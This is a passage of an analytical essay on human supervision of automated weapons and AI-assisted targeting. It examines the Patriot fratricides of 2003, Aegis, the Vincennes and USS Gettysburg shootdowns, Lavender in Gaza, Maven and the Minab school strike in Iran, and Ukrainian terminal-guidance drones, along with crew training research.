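Crews switched on Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles. This was reasonable because a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for people to conduct by hand. Scientists soon disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, but Hawley leaves that question aside and focuses on what the Army concluded. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came out of the war trusting the automatic mode.

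In 1992 Hawley wrote the first version of a paper on supervisors in air defence, which he and two colleagues published in 2005. He urged the Army's system and training developers to be careful with the automatic mode but did not persuade them. The Army later reduced its crews' experience and training.

Later tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that these findings did not reach operator training, and crews continued to believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. By 2002 the Army had reversed its original guidance and made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues' study of automation bias for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

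### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were successful against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The battery so appeared to be under attack, and its rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide. A person with no prior knowledge of a contact needs between 10 and 23 seconds, according to the earlier rough estimates from driving and laboratory studies.

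The battery's operating mode is less clear. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley places the F/A-18 engagement in automatic mode, so their remark presumably refers to the Tornado. If so, a person approved the engagement in the best-known failure of an automatic air defence weapon. The case, which critics often cite against relying on a human veto, would then count just as much against requiring human approval.

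After the Tornado, some commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. They left the automatic mode on but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until someone made a launcher ready. This gave them an improvised veto over every target at once. The F/A-18 was lost under this arrangement, in four steps:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that Patriot reported as a ballistic missile.
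2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the place where the missile should have been. There was no missile, and the seeker picked up the F/A-18.

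The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Nobody decided to attack an aircraft, and the director had not meant to attack anything. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because, it judged, there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The board may be right about the evidence, but to use it, the director had to realise that an order to get ready had led to a missile launch, and then doubt the track, before the interceptor arrived.

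### Hawley's verdict on supervisors

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at sustained monitoring and at keeping the broad awareness they need to intervene well. He writes that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

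Hawley also thinks that an automated weapon becomes fully automatic when its crew lacks enough training, whatever the manual calls it. American air defences had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience the requirement had little effect, and officials would declare it met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

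This strongly supports the critics who say that a human on the loop may be out of the loop in practice. But Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because he thinks a saturation attack by ballistic missiles requires it and operators who trust it too little could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to learn from hard cases when to trust the system, and developers to test a design with skilled operators before it is fixed. He blames much of what happened in 2003 on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

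Hawley had warned the Army in 1992, so he had some interest in being proved right, but others who examined the incidents reached similar conclusions. The Army's board criticised training by rote drills and judged Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

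Hawley's evidence cannot show whether the crews failed because supervision is beyond most people or because the Army had prepared them badly. He leans toward the first explanation and says he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. He also says that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors a design will cause, but not how many there will be or when.

### Withdrawing the authority to fire

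Patriot units operate under the Air Force's control. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, so the order prevented further fratricide. It would also have kept Patriots from intercepting many ballistic missiles, which often arrive before such an authorisation can. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

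The danger of such an order depends on how many real missiles arrive while it is in force. In 2003 that number happened to be zero, so the campaign shows the benefit of the restriction but not the harm it could do. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

The Army also added a setting to the system called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It gives commanders their second look and avoids the problem with standby launchers, where a single order both prepared the missiles and released them. New training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications.

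The Army also planned to change who makes the decision. Officers concluded that having two people in a van conduct each battery's engagements was no longer viable, and they tried out a larger fire coordination centre, similar to the combat information center of an Aegis ship. In a 2006 test of this arrangement and of new software, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. The crews had not met their training goals before the test, so the changes might still work with skilled operators, but the test shows how they worked with the kind of crew the Army was producing.

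Training changed less than equipment did. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, and the course met its goals. Units could then get the training equipment, but the Army mostly did not adopt the teaching method. Soldiers also kept moving to other jobs before they had mastered this one. In 2017 Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

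### Patriot, Aegis and the *Vincennes*

If poor preparation explains much of what happened in 2003, a service that prepares its crews differently should do better. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, which has similar capabilities. The table combines their comparison with Hawley's description of the Patriot crews.

| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
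|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode that assigns identities | Separate rules for querying transponders, assigning identities and removing false tracks |
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement as the default | Decisions by people preferred |
| People involved | Two in a van at each battery | Several qualified sailors to identify a single contact |
| Attitude taught | Trust the system and react quickly | Expect equipment to fail |
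| Worst incidents discussed | Two friendly aircraft, 2003 | One airliner, 1988 |

The Navy's arrangement has more of the intervention points that Hawley found missing in Patriot. For instance, a crew can automate the transponder queries but still decide for itself what each contact is.

Human approval did not prevent the cruiser USS *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels in the Gulf, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS *Stark*. According to Kahn and colleagues, the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

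Kahn and colleagues present this as harm from a bias against automation. The evidence fits that only loosely, because the crew was expecting an attack and seems to have misread the display, or not taken it in, rather than read it correctly and distrusted it. Some of their evidence for the Navy's scepticism also dates from after the incident. The training manual they quote is from 1991 and may reflect lessons from the *Vincennes*.

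The same manual, however, requires the crew to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and it has not sent the correct transponder reply. A person who follows this rule will fire on the damaged fighter in the strait, just as the gun did. People in combat also follow rules written in advance, and those rules can have the same gaps as a machine's.

The comparison can't establish which service has the safer approach, since the two fought different enemies in different airspace and there have been so few disasters. But it does show that leaving the decision to people isn't enough to prevent them. Scharre's view that a well-written Aegis rule would have spared the airliner is plausible because the system already had the correct altitude and identity, which the crew overrode without knowing it.

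### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet. It was protecting the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024. American aircraft had just attacked the Houthis in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected. The threat was real, since the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

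The *Gettysburg* then fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet on a refuelling mission. The jet's two crew members ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it, as Air Force Times (2025) reported from the Navy's investigation.

The Navy's investigation attributes USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 to a decision by the ship's captain, and found that decision wrong given all the information available to him, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Aegis would not have needed his decision in Auto-Special, the one setting in which it fires without a human action. The incident therefore looks like a failure with a human in the loop, although the captain relied on information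 that was wrong partly because of machine errors. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) does not name the Aegis setting in use.

Several things had gone wrong with that picture. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The system that queries transponders kept failing, and the people on watch did not know it. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and someone identified them as cruise missiles.

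By the earlier calculation, a gunner has more than three minutes to follow a low-flying fighter over open water, assuming the radar is pointed in the right direction the whole time. When a contact disappears and then reappears close to the ship, the crew loses the track history that would have shown it was an aircraft on its way home.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. His details are less certain because he wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied partly on unnamed people with knowledge of the events. Eyer says Aegis automatically sends a coded query before any missile launch and will not fire at a contact that returns the right code. This is a real counterpart of the fourth rule in the strait, under which the gun held fire if a contact transmitted a friendly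 code. He writes that software faults unknown to the crew kept some replies from getting through.

The Navy has confirmed part of this. One officer told reporters that the fault between Aegis and the transponder system affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident, TWZ reported.

According to Eyer, some people correctly identified the jet as friendly. One operator on the *Gettysburg* received a friendly reply from it before the helicopter landed. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

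Investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The investigators blamed the lack of what the Navy calls forceful backup, the duty to speak up and keep insisting when a senior officer is about to make a mistake. The ship and the strike group also barely knew each other's habits, having operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days.

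Command by negation, which let the admiral and his watch officer on the carrier overrule the cruiser *Gettysburg* at any time, also failed. The *Gettysburg* launched both missiles within about a minute. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The investigators concluded that the admiral should have prevented the second shot.

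Two incidents bear on one of the better arguments for supervision, that a person who cannot prevent the first mistaken engagement can still prevent the next. On the *Gettysburg*, the supervisors the strike group had were left too little time between the first engagement and the second, and the second jet survived because the missile missed. In 2003, commanders had time to react to the loss of the Tornado, but their response helped cause the loss of the F/A-18.

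### Envelope, veto and judgment

The four incidents failed in different places, and most of them in more than one.

| Incident | Limits and identification rules | Chance to stop the shot | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Less than ten seconds | The crew trusted the classification, as the Army had taught them |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Accepted a false track, and did not stop the seeker from finding an aircraft | A hold on all launchers, which one order released | The director misjudged what the order would do |
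| *Vincennes*, 1988 | No fault found in the Aegis data | The decision to fire was already human | The crew misread correct information |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Friendly identities did not reliably reach the crew or block the shot | The strike group's command did not overrule the cruiser in time | The captain fired on a poor picture, and others did not insist |

The two Patriot losses are the clearest failures of an envelope. The designers' rules for recognising missiles also matched an aircraft in one case and radar interference in the other. The F/A-18 loss also shows an easily missed gap in limits on launching. The batteries' rules determined when a missile could launch, but its seeker then selected a target from whatever was in front of it.

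The veto failed for a different reason each time. The crew that shot down the Tornado had too little time (*t* in the formula for the catch rate). Before the F/A-18 was shot down, the hold on the launchers gave the director ample time, but the director did not notice that the batteries were in automatic mode.

The *Gettysburg* case shows that the formula is too simple for a large crew, because it assumes that the same person notices a mistake and acts on it. On the cruiser and the carrier, the people who recognised the jet could not stop the shot themselves, and had to get the information to those who could in a noisy few minutes. Adding supervisors raises the chance that somebody notices a mistake, but it also adds points at which a warning can fail to get through.

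In all four cases, misidentifying the target made the decision to fire look right. A captain who believes that a cruise missile is about to hit the ship has good reason to shoot. Requiring a person to take the final action therefore provides little protection if that person cannot independently check what the target is. More independent ways to identify the target would probably have helped more than another approval step.

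### What so few incidents can show

Two of the 11 engagements were wrong, a rate of 18 percent, which Hawley's superiors rightly found unacceptable. That rate is a very uncertain estimate of how Patriot would do in another war. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being wrong, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent. But the engagements were not independent, since both losses came from one campaign with the same training and software.

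The rate also leaves out the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and did not attack. When aircraft far outnumber incoming missiles, a large share of a weapon's shots can be wrong even if it almost never misidentifies an aircraft.

The catch rate also cannot be calculated from the record. That would require a count of the mistakes that supervisors stopped, and a prevented shootdown rarely leads to a public investigation. Patriot operators in 2003 could have stopped none of their wrong engagements or eight out of ten, and two aircraft would still have been lost. The third F/A-18 that the *Gettysburg* targeted may have been a prevented shootdown, but it is known only because the ship had fired at two others.

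A tally of destroyed aircraft would also leave out misses. In February 2024, a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two interceptors at an American MQ-9 drone and both missed, as Sprenger (2024) reported in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*.

The war with Iran in 2026 should eventually add much more evidence. According to WPTF's *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are ‘beyond critical’* (2026), the war was the main cause of a shortage of advanced interceptors in Europe that officials called "beyond critical". But the shortage doesn't show how many targets were engaged, because crews often fire more than one missile at a target. Friendly fire also destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait, according to figures compiled by the Congressional Research Service and reported in Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). Those losses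 are evidence for or against supervised automatic weapons only if we know which weapon fired and who or what chose the target.

Most of the record comes from weapons that defend a ship or a base against something flying toward it, usually with few civilians nearby. Even there, these weapons can endanger civilians without mistaking the target. On 9 March 2026 an explosion damaged homes on the island of Sitra in Bahrain. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, compared a video of the launch with images of the damage. They concluded with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood, and they think its explosion at low altitude caused most of the damage. A veto based only on the target's identity would not have prevented this, because the harm came from the interceptor's path.

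The drones that Deveraux imagines hunting for command posts would have a harder task than any of these crews did. Patriot and Aegis had people at the console, communication links that worked much of the time and, in most engagements, attackers that were easier to tell from civilians than a command post would be. Their successes are therefore weak evidence that such drones would be safe, though their failures are still a warning.

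## Does approving every target keep more control?

Critics of supervised weapons usually compare them with having a person approve each target. Recent bombing campaigns in Gaza and Iran show how that approval works for thousands of targets. Software helped people choose what to bomb, and people authorised the strikes, so the campaigns test human approval separately from weapons that fire by themselves.

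### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 built a system called Lavender to find members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) reported that it scored people from 1 to 100. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024), which drew on the same testimony, reports that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men at one stage early in the war. One officer explained that the number depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the threshold was low, the list included police officers and civil defence workers.

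Unit 8200 cross-checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that it was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved the system for sweeping use. According to *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had picked someone. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

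The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of how long he spent on each target, not a measured average. How long he took matters less than what he checked, which was whether the target was a man. If Lavender had mistaken a policeman for a militant, that check could not reveal the error. Even an officer who spent ten minutes on this check and did it perfectly would have caught almost no errors.

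If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on it by mistake. This does not estimate how many people the army killed in error, because being on the list did not necessarily lead to an attack. The error rate would also have changed whenever the army changed the threshold for listing someone.

The size of the list helps explain the short checks. Reviewing all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but 74,000 hours at two hours each. The Guardian reports that in earlier wars, officers discussed whether a person was a legitimate target and a legal adviser signed off. In this war, an officer said, commanders shouted at them to bring more targets.

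The Israeli army rejects much of this. In its published reply, it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It denies using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

Some of the disagreement is about words, since a database that ranks people can work as a target list if officers treat it as one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The army also describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers routinely skipped the human judgment that the rules required. Records of which files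 analysts opened, and for how long, would do more to settle this than further statements from either side.

The officers also described limits that the army had set in advance. Two of them said that in the early weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. At another point the limit was as low as five, and for strikes on the most senior commanders it exceeded 100. The IDF denies making such assessments by category. If the officers are right, Gaza is a warning about advance limits as well as approvals, because somebody senior had time to think about the numbers and still chose ones that an officer called "very lenient".

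### A strike every 86 seconds

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Maven Smart System helped American forces attack more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, grew out of the image-recognition project of the same name. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. It can rank targets, suggest which unit should attack and recommend a munition, and a commander can start all this by clicking on a screen.

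A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and it is tempting to conclude that a person had 86 seconds to review each. But the figure says how often strikes happened, not how long anyone spent thinking about them. Many people can review different targets at once, and they can start before the war does. The average review time is

(number of reviewers × hours each one works) ÷ number of targets

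If 100 people each worked ten hours before the first launch, they could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets. Ten people working the same hours could spend six minutes on each, and the strike rate would be the same.

The United States did prepare much of the first day's work beforehand. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, US forces worked from a target list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had long kept. The opening days of a campaign can also be fast without Maven. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, notes that the Israeli military announced strikes on 1,600 Hezbollah targets in Lebanon in 24 hours in September 2024, or one every 54 seconds.

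The pace in Iran later eased. By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Reviews may have become shorter even as the campaign slowed down. Analysts may have studied a headquarters on the old list for years, but they could not have done that for a launcher found on the tenth day of the war. Klare writes that Maven can process damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes.

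Some observers believe human judgment had largely disappeared from the process. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, contrasts the Iran campaign with authority that commanders delegate in advance, and says deliberation had shrunk "to the vanishing point". It relies on a remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, that AI tools turn processes of hours or days into seconds. The remark does not establish that deliberation shrank, because Cooper also spoke of sifting data in seconds so that leaders could decide, and a staff that spends less time gathering data could spend more time judging it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. If so, commanders used the time saved to attack more targets.

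### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. An Iranian prosecutor put the death toll at 156. The school's site was once part of a base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. There is strong evidence that the missiles were American, since they appear to have been Tomahawks, which neither Iran nor Israel has (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

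By June the US government had officially acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Cooper said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress said the investigator had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command was holding on to it, KEYT reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

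Explanations of the cause have come mostly from unnamed officials and changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. In July, three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share data properly.

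By September the emphasis had moved toward AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review cited outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline overstates the findings, which list the software as one of several causes.

These explanations can all be true. An out-of-date entry may have sat in a database for years before software moved it quickly into a strike plan that people trusted too much. It is less clear how the school got into the plan. Klare refers to an AI-generated target list. The former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) think the compound was more likely on the list that Central Command had built up over decades.

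If Albergotti's sources are right, hurried approval was not the main problem. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but a reviewer would have needed older pictures to notice the change. Software could have compared the pictures, but reviewers usually request that only after noticing something odd. More time with the same file might not have helped them, but a search of public sources probably would have, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

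Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that a human in the loop does not solve the problem, partly because of automation bias, and that the Pentagon needs to repair its whole process for selecting targets. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and later eliminated their positions. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from false assumptions nobody had checked, and that AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

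Minab also counts against deciding early, because a target list is a set of decisions made in advance, and the facts behind this entry had apparently changed. A building can stay on a list for years, whereas a captain's order for a ship's gun expires after an hour.

### Ukraine, where the link fails after the choice

Jamming in Ukraine has led to an arrangement partway between approval and autonomy. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Jammers can cut the radio link near the target, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. If the link is lost, a drone that needs the pilot to steer it will usually miss.

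Developers get around this with software, often called terminal guidance or terminal autonomy, that takes over for the last stretch of the flight. While the link still works, the pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then follows the vehicle in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the signal is lost.

The pilot has chosen an individual target after seeing it, and the drone decides only how to reach it. Under the American definitions, this makes the drone semi-autonomous. The pilot may also know more about the target than the officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender, because the pilot can see what the target vehicle is doing.

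The pilot can call off the drone's attack only while the link works, and only if the designers have allowed for it. A drone that covers its last 500 metres at 25 metres per second flies for 20 seconds, long enough for soldiers to put their hands up or for a civilian car to stop beside them. Armies have long accepted that they can't recall artillery shells, which can take longer to land and are often fired by crews who can't see the target. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers don't affect, so the pilot can keep control until impact.

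A more serious problem arises if the software loses the marked vehicle behind smoke or trees. If it then looks for a replacement, the software is choosing a target that the pilot didn't approve. The interceptor that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 did much the same when it found an aircraft instead of the expected missile. Designers can prevent this by making the drone abandon the attack when it is no longer sure that it is following the original vehicle, but some of the abandoned attacks would have hit the right target.

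Claims that Russia already fields fully autonomous drones go further, because they mean that no pilot marks a target. For the V2U, the main example, the claim comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which can examine wreckage but also has an interest in how allies see the threat. News outlets that repeat the agency's description don't add independent evidence. Physical evidence may not settle the question either. A camera and a powerful onboard computer could let a drone select targets, but a drone also needs them to navigate without satellites or to follow a target that a pilot has marked.

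Russia plausibly has drones that can select targets, but it is much less certain that it regularly lets them do so. A Ukrainian developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, and every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to its reporters said it leaves the final strike to a person. The same article cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in poor weather or other bad conditions. Those figures are old for AI, and Russia may tolerate more mistakes than Ukraine does. A reliable answer about Russia's practice would need evidence of attacks in which no pilot had marked the target.

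### A rushed click or a limit set earlier

This example uses invented numbers to compare a hurried approval with a decision made in advance. Suppose software proposes 1,000 buildings to bomb, and 100 of them are not military targets. A staff of 20 has one eight-hour shift.

If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each building, they finish in about 17 minutes and stop 5 of the 100 mistakes. If they spend half an hour on each, they stop 80 percent of the mistakes they see but have time for only 320 buildings. As a third option, the commander could forbid attacks on any building that an analyst has not checked against current imagery within the past month. Suppose this rule excludes 60 of the mistakes and 200 of the real targets, and reviewers never reject a real target.

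| Arrangement | Wrong buildings attacked | Real targets attacked | Wrong buildings per 100 real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval after 20 seconds | 95 | 900 | 10.6 |
| The commander's rule, with no individual approval | 40 | 700 | 5.7 |
| Approval after half an hour | 6.4 | 288 | 2.2 |
| The rule, then approval after half an hour | 3.5 | 303 | 1.1 |

The rule does better than the rushed click because the commander has thought about a common kind of mistake, while the hurried reviewers have hardly thought about any. This advantage depends entirely on the rule. A rule that excluded only ten of the mistakes would be little better than the click, and one that allowed 20 civilian deaths per junior militant would not exclude any mistaken targets. The last row is also somewhat optimistic, since the mistakes that a good rule misses may be the hardest for reviewers to spot.

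Careful approval does better than the rule alone, but it leaves 680 buildings unexamined at the end of the shift. A backlog like that would be disastrous for a ship under missile attack, but it is usually tolerable for fixed buildings because most of them will still be there the next day. The main advantage of approval over a veto is that it holds back unexamined attacks, which would go ahead under a veto. Commanders lose most of that advantage when they respond to a backlog by shortening the reviews.

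Officers could apparently ignore the reported warnings about the Minab intelligence because they were only advice. If the software had instead enforced a limit, by not scheduling a strike until someone re-verified the target, someone would have had to deliberately lift the block to proceed without that check. Such a block would also have delayed attacks on many real targets, and commanders in a hurry might have removed it. It would restrain them more if only a higher headquarters could remove it.

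Approving each target also leaves a record of who decided to attack it, whereas a veto that nobody uses leaves at most the name of the person on watch. But a name may reveal little about how the decision was made. After a man died in American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. The name may also belong to a junior officer who had no say over the number of targets or the time for each. Someone can also sign limits set in advance, and that person will more often have power over the whole campaign, but will not have considered the particular target.

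Approving targets one at a time does not ensure that anyone learns from a mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of a rule requiring the Pentagon to pause, order an independent audit and account publicly for an attack that gravely harms civilians. Pausing would be dangerous for a ship under attack, but an air force bombing fixed sites can do so more easily, at least for targets that depend on equally old intelligence. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. By early April, American forces had attacked roughly 12,000 more targets.

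## Can live supervision be made effective?

A rule that forces a pause after a grave mistake is one of several ways to make live supervision more effective. Advocates of such measures blame the failures so far on badly designed weapons and badly prepared crews, and think both can be fixed. They are at least right that supervision has not been tested fairly on Patriot, because the US Army has not prepared its operators as its own researchers recommended.

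### What training has achieved

Crews can be good at routine engagements and still fail when a situation is not what it seems. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, describe a Patriot battalion that expected soldiers to earn the basic crew certificate within 180 days of arriving and the advanced one within 270. Army personnel compared the basic certificate to a learner's permit. For similar work, an Israeli Patriot officer trains and serves for at least 31 months before full certification, and an American en route air traffic controller for 28 to 40 months. Hawley and Mares think such jobs take about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, based on a rule of thumb from the psychologist Donald Norman. These figures don't measure how many mistakes people catch after training this long.

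Hawley and Mares also want crews to face surprises that nobody has briefed them on. Replaying the shootdowns of 2003 is not enough, because the next anomaly will be different. A scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, because they learn to recognise it.

The Army was slow to act on this advice. According to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, the software upgrade that followed the 2003 shootdowns increased some operators' workload and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Before a later test, DOT&E reported that no money was available to fix the training and that managers had accepted the risk to the test's results. In that test, Patriot successfully engaged all five targets, but DOT&E still found the training inadequate for complex engagements, as it had in three earlier tests. Success against test targets is therefore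 weak evidence that the crew could have stopped a mistake.

A small trial suggests how hard the judgments required for live supervision are. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, gave 20 Patriot soldiers five computer scenarios and compared their decisions with those of experts. Average scores fell from 76 percent in the easiest scenario to between 42 and 53 percent in the three hardest. After about two hours of training, the soldiers rated themselves significantly better at 6 of 11 skills, mostly setting priorities and anticipating the enemy. They did not rate themselves significantly better at countering a wrong classification, the skill a supervisor with a veto most needs.

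Graves and colleagues did not use a comparison group or test whether the soldiers later performed better. They scored the quality of decisions but not their speed. Some soldiers disputed the experts' answers, for instance about how urgent a swarm of Harpy drones was, so even experts may not agree on the right answer in the hardest cases.

Crews may also misjudge their own weaknesses. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and had them rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. The interviewees put an incomplete understanding of the system first and automation bias near the bottom. Most said the Army's warnings had taught them not to simply accept what the system recommended. The warrant officers, the technical specialists, worried more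 about automation bias than the others did. The warnings may have worked, but the crews' confidence is weak evidence of that, because people in experiments often follow bad advice without realising it.

Drzymala and colleagues propose seven changes to training but did not test them. They want operators to learn both which buttons to press and why the system does what it does, and to learn one another's jobs before they deploy. They concede that vigilance is hard to train at home, because crews rarely stand watches of 12 to 24 hours until they are in a war zone.

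### Eight measures and what they cost

The table shows which part of the catch rate each measure should raise: the time for a veto (*t*), how often supervisors notice mistakes (*n*) or their willingness to stop them (*a*).

| Measure | Share it should raise | Cost in speed | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points where a person can step in | *t* and *a* | None if the weapon carries on by default | Use on Aegis |
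| Automatic hold on doubtful tracks | *t* | Delays shots at real threats among them | Arithmetic; a cruder hold failed in 2003 |
| Authority that lapses unless renewed | *t*, for later mistakes | The time it takes to renew | Arithmetic |
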